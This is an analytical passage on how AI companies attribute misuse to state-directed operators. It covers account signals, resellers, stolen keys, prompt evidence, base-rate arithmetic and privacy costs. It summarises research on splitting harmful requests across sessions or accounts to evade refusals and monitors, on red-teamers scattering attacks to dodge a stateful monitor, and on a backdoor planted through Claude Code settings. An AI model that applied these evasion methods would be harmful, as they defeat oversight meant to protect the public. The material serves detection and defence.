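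Everyone who connects through the same VPN exit node appears to Claude to have the same IP address. The match therefore shows that two users bought the same VPN service and connected through the same server, possibly months apart. They might have been colleagues following the same office instructions. They might also have picked a popular service independently, which is likelier for people in China than for two customers chosen at random, because anyone there needs a way around the block to use Claude. Knowing how many other Claude users shared the node would help settle the question, but Anthropic hasn't published that number. It treats the node as a lead and says it is still mapping the full extent of the operations. The case that the three belong together also rests on their common mission and their targets.

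Matching records can be good evidence that two accounts belong together without identifying their owner. In another Chinese case, Anthropic found a second group of accounts through infrastructure it shared with the first. The accounts produced daily briefings for officials about dissidents and foreign news coverage. Anthropic has high confidence that the same actor ran both groups, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor with government clients.

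A match with an account that the company has already banned deserves particular attention, because the company knows what the earlier account was used for. Anthropic had several reasons to suspect an account used to help write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. Someone had created the account from a random email address shortly before using it, and had run it through anonymising servers in the United States. Its logins also traced back to proxies shared with a banned account farm, an operation that opens accounts in bulk.

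The proxies were the most informative of these details, since a privacy-minded customer's account could also show the others. But they pointed to the person who ran the account, a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Only one of those customers had asked for the grant application, which was for a state-associated laboratory, and that customer finished it in about an hour. Anthropic learned nothing about that customer from the proxies and found out about the laboratory from the text of the application.

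Linking accounts by shared details can also group unrelated customers. If account A shares a proxy with account B, and B shares a card with account C, a program that follows every match will put A and C in the same cluster, although they share no details. Proxies and resellers make this mistake easy because they put strangers behind the same details.

### Resellers and pools of accounts

The transfer stations that resell access to Claude in China create thousands of accounts using false identities and stolen cards. A state-directed operator who buys access from them doesn't need a foreign phone number or card, because the reseller has already supplied both.

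Moonshot AI relayed its customers' requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, which averaged fewer than six requests a day each. A programmer using an AI agent can exceed that with one instruction, because the agent sends a new request at each step. Most of the accounts also appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic sells its service, so an investigator who opened one at random might have seen an ordinary light user.

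Other pools were smaller and busier. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, rotated through 273 accounts and put 770,609 exchanges through Claude in ten days, or roughly 280 per account per day if those accounts carried all of it. The phone maker Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 requests through over 1,500 accounts in 20 days, about 13 per account per day. Volume thresholds might catch accounts like Zhipu's but would miss most of Moonshot's unless the traffic was spread very unevenly among them. An investigator has a better chance of finding a pool like Moonshot's by looking for what the accounts have in common.

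Anthropic attributes Moonshot's pool to the company with high confidence and reports no government instruction, so the pool is not an example of a state-directed operation. Moonshot had a commercial motive, since it saved at least some of the relayed exchanges to train its models. The customer with probable military ties didn't know that Claude was involved, so their presence in the traffic is not evidence that the state directed Moonshot.

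An AI company that finds a pool of accounts still doesn't know what kind of customer is using it. Anthropic found virologists, scammers and ordinary software users behind resellers and relays, and some of the accounts that Alibaba's operators used also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Similar Chinese proxy networks served a studio whose dating apps passed off more than 4,700 AI personas as real people. Anthropic closed most of the studio's accounts through its general enforcement against account abuse. Such enforcement can remove a state-directed user without anyone noticing that the user was state-directed.

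A reseller may hide who owns it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company MiniMax built a reselling service through a shell company that doesn't disclose its parent. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic thinks the service exists to collect conversations for training.

Many people who buy from resellers are presumably developers who want a good model that isn't sold directly in their country, or who want it at a lower price. They are breaking the AI company's rules, or helping someone else break them, but they don't work for a government. Treating every customer of a Chinese reseller as a suspected state operator would flag a very large number of people, few of whom are state operators.

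### Stolen keys and hijacked tools

The signals described so far all depend on the account belonging to the person who uses it, or at least to someone that person has paid. When an operator uses a stolen API key, the email, phone number, card and creation date are all genuine, but they are the victim's.

A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties in spring 2026 wrote a program that searched published software for keys left there by mistake, checked which ones worked and rotated requests among them. Anthropic says a stolen key provides "cover". It counted 42 targets, and the hacktivist got into at least 14 of them.

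Anthropic doesn't link this hacktivist to any government. But a state-directed operator could hide in the same way, possibly without knowing it, because resellers also buy stolen keys. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold supposedly cheap access to Claude, sent the customers to a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. Those customers could then appear responsible for a stranger's activity.

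Demand for such accounts seems to be growing. SecurityBrief, summarising one of Google's 2026 threat reports, says average underground prices for logins to Claude, Gemini and AI coding tools more than doubled during the year. In one intrusion, the attacker used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud account and switched on AI services there. Newly activated AI services are normally worth checking, but these belonged to an established company.

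The owner of a hijacked account may notice the misuse before the AI company does. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) covers attackers who hijack companies' AI services and run up charges large enough for any finance department to question. Criminals who want free computing cause bills like that, but someone who wants to write reports or translate documents unnoticed could add only a few dollars a month to a large customer's bill, and it might take a very long time for anyone to ask why.

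An AI company may still be able to spot a stolen key if requests start arriving from an unfamiliar network or their subject suddenly changes from customer service to breaking into websites. It then has to act quickly, without mistaking the victim for the culprit. One criminal group connected with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and extorting its owners, used a single victim's key for about three weeks.

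In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported on hackers who didn't need an AI account. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) summarises the case. A suspected North Korean group, which Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, broke into several cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe after using AI to help deceive people. It then reached the victims' internal code repositories and changed the configuration files for Claude Code. The altered settings made Claude Code download a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder back in.

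Every account detail in these intrusions would have been correct, because the real customer was using their usual computer and network. The hackers were not customers, so even perfect checks at sign-up would have made no difference.

The useful evidence was in the victims' repositories, which normally record who changed a file and when. Software companies already had a reason to check such files because Jamf, a security company, had found hackers linked to North Korea hiding malware in a project's settings for VS Code, a widely used code editor, and sending the project to job applicants as a test.

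## Signals in what the account asks the model to do

An operator can replace an email address or an IP address in minutes, but the work is harder to disguise because the model can't help with a task until someone describes it. People who work for a government often describe it the way their office does, pasting in its forms, using its jargon and asking for help with reports to their boss. These habits are some of investigators' best evidence, but they are little help when thousands of other customers make the same requests.

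### Official paperwork

Anthropic banned a group of accounts, probably based in China, that compiled files on religious leaders and members of the Chinese diaspora. The targets included Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The requests followed templates with titles such as "personnel research drafts" and "clue reports". Each document had to list the target's China-related activities, scandals and any *zhuashou* ("grab handle"), meaning leverage over the person. China's United Front Work Department, which co-opts or pressures groups that the Communist Party sees as a threat, uses the term.

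*Zhuashou* alone would be weak evidence, since Chinese managers use the word for any practical way into a task. The other evidence is harder to explain innocently. The operator told Claude to write from "China's standpoint" and to call the Tibetan administration in exile an "illegal separatist administration". They also gathered floor plans of places of worship. A scholar of religion might study the same people but wouldn't need their exploitable weaknesses in a set format. One user also said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

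The three "stability maintenance" operations, which Anthropic thinks may be connected, produced similar documents. The police academy student had Claude sort ten private citizens by what the authorities should do to them. The categories included stopping people before they could file a petition, coercively summoning them (labeled "talk to"), and closely monitoring their movements and communications. Few people outside a police force would need such a list, although a student might write one as coursework. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone acted on it.

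The state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings in a government format on dissidents abroad. It also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. That request looks suspicious because the account's briefings label major human rights organisations as hostile forces. On its own, it could come from someone who wants to join the march, so a classifier that scores one request at a time could easily miss it. Anthropic admits that in one of its stability-maintenance cases, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention.

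An official format is better evidence of who will read a document than of who wrote it. In the Chinese operation that produced daily briefings on dissidents and foreign news coverage, the user had Claude write "Taiwan authorities" instead of "Taiwan government" and put scare quotes around "human rights violations". Some briefings recommended enforcement action that only a state could take, but Anthropic thinks the user was probably a contractor, who would have good reason to copy a client's house style.

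### Reports to the boss

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts, both probably from the People's Republic of China (PRC), whose users had ChatGPT edit their work reports. Users in one cluster posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Their reports discussed how to create believable everyday personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts, and stop the platform from noticing that the accounts were coordinated. OpenAI thinks the users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

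A marketing agency might write much of the same material, since agencies also invent personas, test topics and report to clients. An agency would have more trouble explaining the plans to avoid detection or the requests for insults aimed at the Chinese dissident Li Ying, which ChatGPT refused to write.

The other cluster produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Its users also asked the model to assess how the public might react to protests, school bullying, crowd movements in Shanghai, petitioning and traffic enforcement. A Chinese police force would have more reason than a cartoonist to ask about these subjects. One user called their social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI concluded from this vocabulary that the accounts probably served the Communist Party's interests, but it could not tell which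 institution the users worked for.

Covert operators have trouble hiding their work in reports because a report that leaves out the operation is of little use to their boss. One researcher, who was redesigning toxins for a national research programme, wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague, but the reports still described the work as a state priority. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher intended harm.

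Other users state their jobs. One in China said they edited an internal defence intelligence publication and led a team of three. But users can lie. The user who drafted the anti-torpedo proposal claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, although the proposal was in Chinese and Anthropic thinks it was meant for the Chinese navy. An investigator can check a claimed job against the rest of the work in the account, but that doesn't establish who is paying for the work.

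### Standing instructions

People who use a model every day often save their instructions in a file, which can be more useful to an investigator than any single request. In one influence campaign, the operator gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and a doctrine file that repeated the same mission across hundreds of sessions, which was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The file listed senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of the work, and Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence.

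The Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI that included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. A role-play prompt is weak evidence alone, because novelists, students and players of war games also ask models to play spies. It is stronger evidence when the account then has the model produce a government briefing every day.

An operator can easily remove an employer's name from a saved file, but removing the mission is harder because the model can't produce the right work without some version of it. The operator can still do much of the planning elsewhere. The Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic did most of it offline, then gave Claude topics and talking points. According to Anthropic, most of the resulting content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist.

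### Requests that look ordinary

A Russian buyer who called themselves a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for German magnetometers, several thousand solar wafers of the kind used in space, and oxygen systems for aircrew. They asked it to find suppliers, draft emails requesting quotes, and write tender documents. Importers of laboratory equipment routinely do the same work, and Anthropic says each request seemed mundane.

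In the emails, the buyer said they did foreign outreach for an unnamed research organisation, but asked for delivery to Russia. The clearest evidence was in briefings the buyer wrote with Claude for their director, which described the purchases as a way around European trade controls and proposed sending the goods through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". If the buyer had written the briefings without Claude, an investigator would have had to infer the purpose from many requests for quotes. Even with the briefings, Anthropic could not confirm that every order was for the Russian government or its defence industry.

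The Russian drone-swarm team left both kinds of evidence. One account contained software that sorted scraped footage of fighting in Ukraine into "enemy" and "friendly" targets, and the team repeatedly used a fixed point in the Donetsk region for demonstration strikes. A content filter could have found this account but none of the other eight, which the team used only for ordinary freelance work.

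The Iranian who built malware through free accounts in 16 one-person organisations split the work into tasks that looked like routine web development, such as making a login page or a landing page. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the work was split across later, smaller sessions. Anthropic doesn't name a government office behind this operator, but the weapons developers in northern Yemen also split up their work, and anyone else could do the same.

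Splitting a project across accounts defeats a classifier that judges each conversation separately. To see the whole project, a company must first link the accounts, perhaps through a shared device or network address, and then read their conversations together. An operator who avoids such overlaps might never prompt that review. The coding requests of a North Korean IT worker with a steady job are even harder to identify as suspicious, because they would not reveal a malicious project even if an investigator read them all together.

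### Why skill is a poor guide to who is behind an account

Investigators used to treat sophisticated hacking as a sign that a government was involved, because few others could afford the people to do it. Anthropic now says that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation. Its main evidence is that a lone hacktivist with stolen API keys, criminals connected with ShinyHunters and a Russian espionage operator all used AI agents to attack many victims, built their own tools and processed large amounts of stolen data.

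State and non-state hackers can look similar because they use the same AI tools. When a model writes the malware, the quality of the code mostly reflects the model's ability. Anyone can also download free software that coordinates AI agents to carry out an attack. A government hacker using it may look like a teenager using it, while an unskilled official can look like an expert. The group in Changsha, which included two undergraduates, set up a process that found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown security flaws in one month.

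Anthropic also studied a larger set of attackers in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The study covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. The researchers chose them from a larger number of banned accounts because these had enough detail to match each user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 such actions.

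They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components: the threat posed by the user, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. They added the components because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one was missing. For example, someone who built working malware but had no known victim would have scored zero.

The user's technical skill is part of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before comparing skill with the rest. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). The number of techniques a user tried was about as weak a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques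 on average and the most skilled about 20.

A state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100. The campaign used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users tried. It stood out because the attackers had built software around Claude Code that let it carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help.

However, the study measured how dangerous users were and did not test whether skill distinguishes government hackers from others. Its published results don't separate state-directed accounts from the rest. The correlation is consistent with Anthropic's claim about who is behind an operation but doesn't establish it. The claim therefore rests on Anthropic's case studies, which it chose because they were notable.

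A sample of banned accounts also excludes any that Anthropic missed. Someone who used Claude only for harmless-looking parts of an operation, or did the incriminating work on a local model, would not be among the 832. If skilled operators hide better, the sample contains mostly careless ones, and the true relationship between skill and risk could be stronger or weaker than 0.28. The same problem affects the study's most alarming trend, a rise in the share of users at medium risk or above from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

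An attacker's choice of targets is probably better evidence of state direction than their skill. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts whose users wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, a combination it regarded as typical of work for Chinese intelligence. A commercial spy might choose the same targets, but the activity also overlapped with that of hacking groups security companies had already described, and the email address behind at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly sent phishing messages.

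### Repeated prompts and writing style

Someone who opens a new account usually goes back to the same job, often with the same prompt. The Bangladeshi propagandist with 29 accounts used a program that asked Claude for batches of exactly 15 headlines, three fake stories and 15 image prompts. An operator might change their card and IP address but forget to change those numbers. Someone in Kenya repeatedly asked for exactly 50 political tweets and used the same template to advertise shops, so a search for the template could find both kinds of work.

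Shared text can also link people whose account records have nothing in common. Anthropic found a group of accounts promoting the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. The accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. But the users worked through one AI agent platform with saved lists of banned words and approved sources, and they followed the same playbook throughout. At least four of them worked for the movement's media outlets.

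These users were colleagues, and a shared prompt often indicates a group like this. If everyone in the Chinese state security bureau followed its AI manual, their accounts would contain the same text. But the accounts of strangers who had copied a popular prompt from the internet would also contain matching text.

Writing style might be more personal than a saved prompt, and AI companies see writing that social networks don't. A propaganda post written by a model has the model's style, but the request for it is usually in the operator's own words. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied prompt wording as a privacy risk in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* Some services remove identifying details such as IP addresses before passing customers' prompts to AI companies, and the researchers tested whether the companies could still tell from the wording alone who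 had written them.

The researchers used real conversations from two collections. They took 172,509 conversations between 25,357 users and OpenAI's models from WildChat, and 3,989 sessions in which 146 programmers worked with coding agents from SWE-Chat. They kept only what the users had typed, which was usually short, with a median of 45 words per conversation in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat.

The researchers treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and used varying amounts of older conversations as the history a company would already have. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 turned each conversation into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations had similar lists. In the simplest test, a program found the known conversation closest to each anonymous one and guessed that the same person had written both. It could also decide that the writer was a stranger, since many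 of the anonymous users did not appear in the history.

The main measure was the share of known users for whom the program correctly matched at least one conversation. The researchers set the threshold so that the program wrongly matched at least one conversation for no more than 10% of strangers. At that threshold, it identified about 50–75% of the programmers and up to about 10% of the WildChat users. Random guessing identified no more than 5% of the programmers and 1% of the WildChat users. The programmers' result is much less certain because it is based on only about 30 people, so each person changes the figure by about three percentage points.

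The match rate fell when the known conversations were older, so matching may work less well on a banned operator who waits a few months before returning. Tools that rewrote prompts to hide names and personal style barely changed the match rate, partly because the measure counts a person as identified after a single correct match. An operator trying to stay hidden would likewise have to disguise every conversation.

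Pham and colleagues also tried grouping anonymous conversations by author without any history. On a scale where 1 means perfect groups, their methods scored 0.4–0.6, while simple baselines such as random grouping scored 0.1–0.3. Groups of that quality might give an investigator a starting point, but they would contain many mistakes.

It is unclear how well these results apply to covert operators. The researchers removed file paths, web addresses and project names from the programming sessions, but the program could probably still recognise what someone was working on. If so, some of its success came from matching projects, and it might confuse two colleagues on the same project. The WildChat test also left out some of the text shared between users, which investigators use as evidence. The researchers deleted conversations from different users that began or ended with the same 50 characters,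 because a manual check suggested that most came from automated bots. This rule would also have deleted the conversations of a propagandist who sent OpenAI's models one fixed prompt from several IP addresses.

### The cost to other customers' privacy

The threshold in the study would be far too loose for searching a whole customer base. At the same error rate, a company that compared 100,000 innocent accounts with its files on banned operators would wrongly match 10,000 of them. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches but also miss more operators.

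Someone would then have to read the conversations in the matched accounts. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and they might be much less candid if they expected an investigator to read them. Even correct matches expose material unrelated to the investigation. The drone team's eight freelance accounts, for example, may have contained details about clients who knew nothing about the drone work.

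Searching for official vocabulary risks flagging people outside the government who handle its documents. A journalist translating a leaked Chinese police directive would paste in the same template and terms as the officer who wrote it, and so would an exile trying to understand why the police had questioned a relative. The people such documents target are among the outsiders most likely to handle them. A filter that also treated writing in Chinese, Persian or Russian as suspicious would flag millions more customers who have nothing to do with any government.

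Matching by style also threatens the privacy of people who have chosen to be anonymous. The method that links a banned propagandist to a new account could link a whistleblower's anonymous question to the account that bears their name. Pham and colleagues assumed that the company serves its customers faithfully but is curious about who they are. A court, or a government with legal power over the company, might want to identify customers for other reasons.

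The company must also keep old conversations to compare them with new ones. Anthropic argues that its most advanced biology capabilities will need at least basic data retention, along with checks on users and their institutions, because a classifier can't reliably judge a scientist's intent. That may be reasonable for work on dangerous viruses, but it would be harder to justify for everyone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a report.

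A company could reduce the intrusion by keeping only the conversations of banned operators and comparing them only with accounts already suspected for another reason, such as a shared proxy. Far fewer innocent people would have their conversations read, but the search would find only operators who had been caught before and had also made some other mistake.

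## From a weak signal to a short list worth investigating

Rented servers, foreign phone numbers and official-sounding prompts also turn up in innocent accounts. How much a signal helps depends on how often it appears among operators and among everyone else, and on the size of each group. Almost all customers are innocent, so even a signal that rarely flags an innocent account can produce more false alarms than investigators can check.

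### A worked example

In this invented example, a company has 10 million accounts, and state-directed operators run 1,000 of them. The base rate, meaning the share of all accounts that are state-directed, is 1 in 10,000. One signal fires on 80% of the operators' accounts and 1% of the rest.

The signal flags 800 operators, but it also flags 1% of the other accounts, which is 99,990. Of the more than 100,000 flagged accounts, fewer than 1% belong to operators. If the company banned everyone on the list, it would remove about 125 innocent customers for each operator.

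A second signal fires on half of the operators and on 0.5% of innocent accounts. Its value depends on whether it is independent of the first. The two signals are independent if innocent accounts with the first are no more likely than other innocent accounts to have the second, and the same holds among operators.

| Rule | Operators flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
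|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 800 | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| Both signals, if independent | 400 | about 500 | 44% |
| Both signals, if the second fires on 10% of the innocent accounts already flagged | 400 | 9,999 | 4% |

The second signal also halves the number of operators on the list. Requiring both signals means missing 600 of the 1,000.

Investigators can do the same calculation with likelihood ratios. A signal's likelihood ratio is how often it fires on operators divided by how often it fires on innocent accounts. The first signal's ratio is 80% divided by 1%, or 80. The second signal's ratio is 50% divided by 0.5%, or 100. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds:

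odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The odds that an account is state-directed start at 1 to 9,999. The first signal raises them to about 1 to 125, and an independent second signal raises them to 4 to 5, which is the 44% in the table. If the second signal fires on 10% of the innocent accounts already flagged, its likelihood ratio among flagged accounts is 50% divided by 10%, or 5, and the odds reach only 1 to 25. Reaching even odds from this base rate takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 10,000.

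The base rate matters as much as the signals, and nobody knows it. If there were only 100 operators, the two independent signals together would flag 40 of them along with about 500 innocent accounts, so 7% of flags would be right. With 10,000 operators, 89% would be right. A tip from outside helps because operators make up a larger share of the accounts being checked. If a partner supplies a list of 1,000 accounts and one in ten belongs to an operator, the first signal alone picks out 80 operators and 9 innocent customers.

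A company can measure how often a signal fires on innocent accounts by testing it on a random sample of accounts, since nearly all of them will be innocent. It is much harder to measure how often the signal fires on operators, because the company can only test it on the ones it has caught. If investigators found most of those by looking for VPNs, VPN use will seem nearly universal among operators.

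### Why proxies and phone numbers overlap

Someone in China who wants to use Claude needs a way around the block, such as a proxy, and usually a phone number from another country. Both signals come from living somewhere the company doesn't offer its service. Once investigators know that an account uses a proxy, a foreign phone number adds little information. A foreign bank card or a mismatch between the browser's time zone and the IP address might have the same cause.

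The same thing happens with legitimate customers. A Brazilian student in Lisbon might keep a Brazilian phone number, pay with a parent's card and use a VPN to watch Brazilian television. A program that treated these three details as independent would multiply three ratios and rate the student as almost certainly hiding something.

A second signal adds more evidence if it has a different cause from the first. For example, people who use proxies are probably not much more likely than others to share a rarely used server with a banned account. Investigators should still count how many innocent accounts show both signals, because intuition is a poor guide to which signals occur together.

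### Who gets flagged by mistake

AI companies' threat reports seldom describe the customers whom investigators flagged and then cleared. Judging by the signals, many of them are probably VPN users, travellers, migrants, and journalists and exiles who handle Chinese official documents. The signals used to detect fake IT workers also flag honest remote workers, especially those with two clients, a borrowed address or poor English.

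Korean and Chinese speakers are likely to appear in several of these groups at once, but adding language or nationality as a signal helps little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of the 10 million customers write in Korean and that 10% of the 1,000 operators do. The likelihood ratio is 5. Flagging everyone who writes in Korean would put 100 operators on a list of 200,000 people, or one in 2,000.

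Even that is probably generous. A North Korean posing as an American programmer does most of the job in English, and anyone who learns that Korean prompts attract attention can stop writing them. The signal would then flag mostly legitimate customers. It also overlaps with the other signals, since Korean and Chinese speakers abroad are more likely than most customers to have foreign phone numbers.

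Counting false alarms understates the harm, because the same people are wrongly flagged repeatedly. A customer who grew up speaking Chinese will still speak it at the next review, whereas a traveller stops looking suspicious after returning home. Some of these customers left China or North Korea to escape the governments that the company suspects them of serving. They may also depend on a chatbot more than most people do, because they work in a second language.

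Even if the rules leave out nationality, time zones, phone prefixes and names can stand in for it. A company could check for this by comparing how often it flags and then clears accounts in different languages. If this happens to a much larger share of Korean-language accounts than French-language ones, some signal is probably standing in for language.

Language can still help investigators understand a case they opened for another reason. In the anti-torpedo case, the user claimed to work for an American defence manufacturer but had the proposal written in Chinese. That contradiction was the evidence, and it would not have arisen with a Chinese-speaking engineer who made no such claim.

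### Links to a state institution

A link to a government laboratory should be a much better signal than a VPN, but it may still lead mostly to civilian research. Anthropic came close to testing this with a 30-day sweep of activity tied to adversarial state institutions. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for both beneficial and harmful use.

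Even among accounts with this much stronger link, most of what investigators found was not weapons work. We can't calculate a precise error rate from the sweep, because Anthropic counted research efforts rather than accounts and didn't say how many were worrying or how it established the links. Anthropic also didn't test whether the researchers were acting on government orders. Most scientists at state universities choose much of their own work, and working there doesn't make someone a covert operator.

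Reading an account's research doesn't always reveal its purpose. One state-supported researcher used Claude to build an atlas of toxins from venomous animals and a program for optimising them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but some of the compounds act on targets that can cause paralysis. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. The company banned the account for evading its regional restrictions, which did not require deciding what the toxins were for.

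### Judging an account by its history

A classifier that scores one request at a time can miss an operator who splits a project into harmless-looking requests, because no single score is high. It is also more likely to flag innocent customers the more they use the service. If each request has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one.

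In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking at a customer's whole history works better than checking each request alone. One of their examples was fake job applicants who asked for cover letters and interview answers separately. Their controlled test needed questions that a safe model would refuse and a weak model couldn't answer, so they had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from a public test of hazardous knowledge to make them more harmful. They kept only those that several strong models answered the same way, safety-trained Claude models refused, and weaker models usually got wrong. About 1% passed, including 50 multiple-choice biology questions.

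The simulated attacker used a weak model to break each question into innocent-looking parts, sent the parts to a strong model, and had the weak model combine the answers. GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused to answer. Splitting the questions raised this to 45.3%.

The researchers then tried to detect the attacker, measuring each detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, a model built to screen prompts, scored 0.60 on the split questions and 0.76 after training on examples of them. After the same kind of training, it scored 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into answering.

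To judge whole accounts, the researchers had a model review a list of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts. They didn't use the latest prompts because an attacker could push harmful ones off the list by asking harmless questions. With the list, the trained Llama Guard's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, while the score of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A history seems to help most when the model is good at finding connections between prompts.

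There were still many false alarms. When the researchers set the detectors to catch 90% of the harmful cases and made one prompt in 100 harmful, only 1.5% of the flags on single prompts were right. For the account lists, the figure was 13%, and it stayed between 13% and 19% even when harmful prompts were far rarer, so more than four in five flagged users were innocent. The harmless prompts were also about hazardous biology, which made the test harder than if they had been about unrelated topics, but harmful use would be much rarer at a real company.

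*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) instead recorded which components of an attack, such as a fake login page and a phishing email, the AI had produced for each user. Experts listed the components, a model checked each session for them, and the program flagged users who had accumulated enough across sessions. This caught 75.0% of attacks, while judging each session alone caught 44.6%. About 95% of the flags were right, but the test set was balanced. If half of the cases were attacks, those figures imply that the program wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless users. In the invented company, that would be roughly 360,000 people.

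An analyst could write a similar list for the North Korean job scheme that includes an invented career, requests for answers during a live interview, and an advert for someone to host a laptop. Most job-seekers who exaggerate would also show the first two signs, so the advert would need much more weight than the others. Nobody could write such a list for a scheme that investigators hadn't seen before.

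### When the history is spread over several accounts

Keeping a history works only if the company knows which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues acknowledged in the 2025 benchmark that a determined attacker could rotate accounts. They argued that this makes things harder for the attacker, since each new account may need another payment method and another verification, and the switching itself may look unusual. They also cited the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and stopped partly by banning accounts, as evidence that watching accounts can work in practice.

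These are reasons to expect fewer successful rotations, but the benchmark didn't test any. The costs are also lower for someone who buys access from a reseller, because the reseller has already paid them.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested attacks spread across accounts by simulating a supervising AI that divided hacking exercises among agents, each of which saw only a small, ordinary-looking task. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only about 20% as often as earlier kinds of attack. The new monitor grouped similar conversations from different accounts. When a group contained enough mildly suspicious conversations, a model read them together.

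With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor detected 65.8% of the attacks while flagging 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor detected 55% at the same false-alarm rate. The advantage was larger with only ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, so it might be even smaller at a real company, where harmful conversations are probably rarer. If each innocent customer of the invented company had just one conversation, a monitor with a 1.47% false-alarm rate would flag about 147,000 of them.

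Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor. They found that varying file names or vocabulary could scatter an attack among several groups and delay a review. But they tended to reuse variants of the same attack after changing accounts, which helped the monitor detect them. State-directed operators who paste the same template into each new account make a similar mistake. Grouping by similarity also risks flagging innocent customers, since a class of security students doing the same homework would look like a coordinated team.

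### Working backwards from an agent

Sometimes people can see the harm an AI agent is doing but not which account is running it. A dissident may be talking to a fake persona that an agent runs, or a company may be watching an agent break into its network. The AI company has the agent's conversations but can't tell from its records which of its many customers is responsible.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to the account running it. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. The agent passes the marker to its AI model, and the AI company finds the account by searching its records from a short period around that time for the marker.

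The simplest marker is a made-up reference code in a reply to the agent. In tests where nobody tried to remove the codes, the search found every one the researchers had planted in a conversation. But a program that rewrites incoming messages can destroy a code, so they also tried markers based on meaning and style. For conversations, they listed 30 writing patterns, secretly chose five, and rewrote the human side's messages to include them. The AI company would look for conversations with at least three of the five.

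The looser matching rule found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones. The share of marked conversations it found fell to 83.1% after general rephrasing, and to 19.2% when the simulated operator knew all 30 possible patterns and rewrote any that appeared. A stricter rule requiring six of nine patterns found 79.0% of marked conversations without rewriting and wrongly matched 0.20% of unmarked ones.

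The base rate matters here too, but the short time window limits the number of conversations to check. If 50,000 conversations were active at the time and one belonged to the agent, the looser rule would wrongly match about 750 and the stricter rule about 100. An investigator could narrow the list by trying again with different patterns, though some innocent people might match both times because of how they write. As with proxies and phone numbers, the frequency of each pattern doesn't show how often patterns occur together. Chocron and colleagues recognised this, so they measured the false matches directly.

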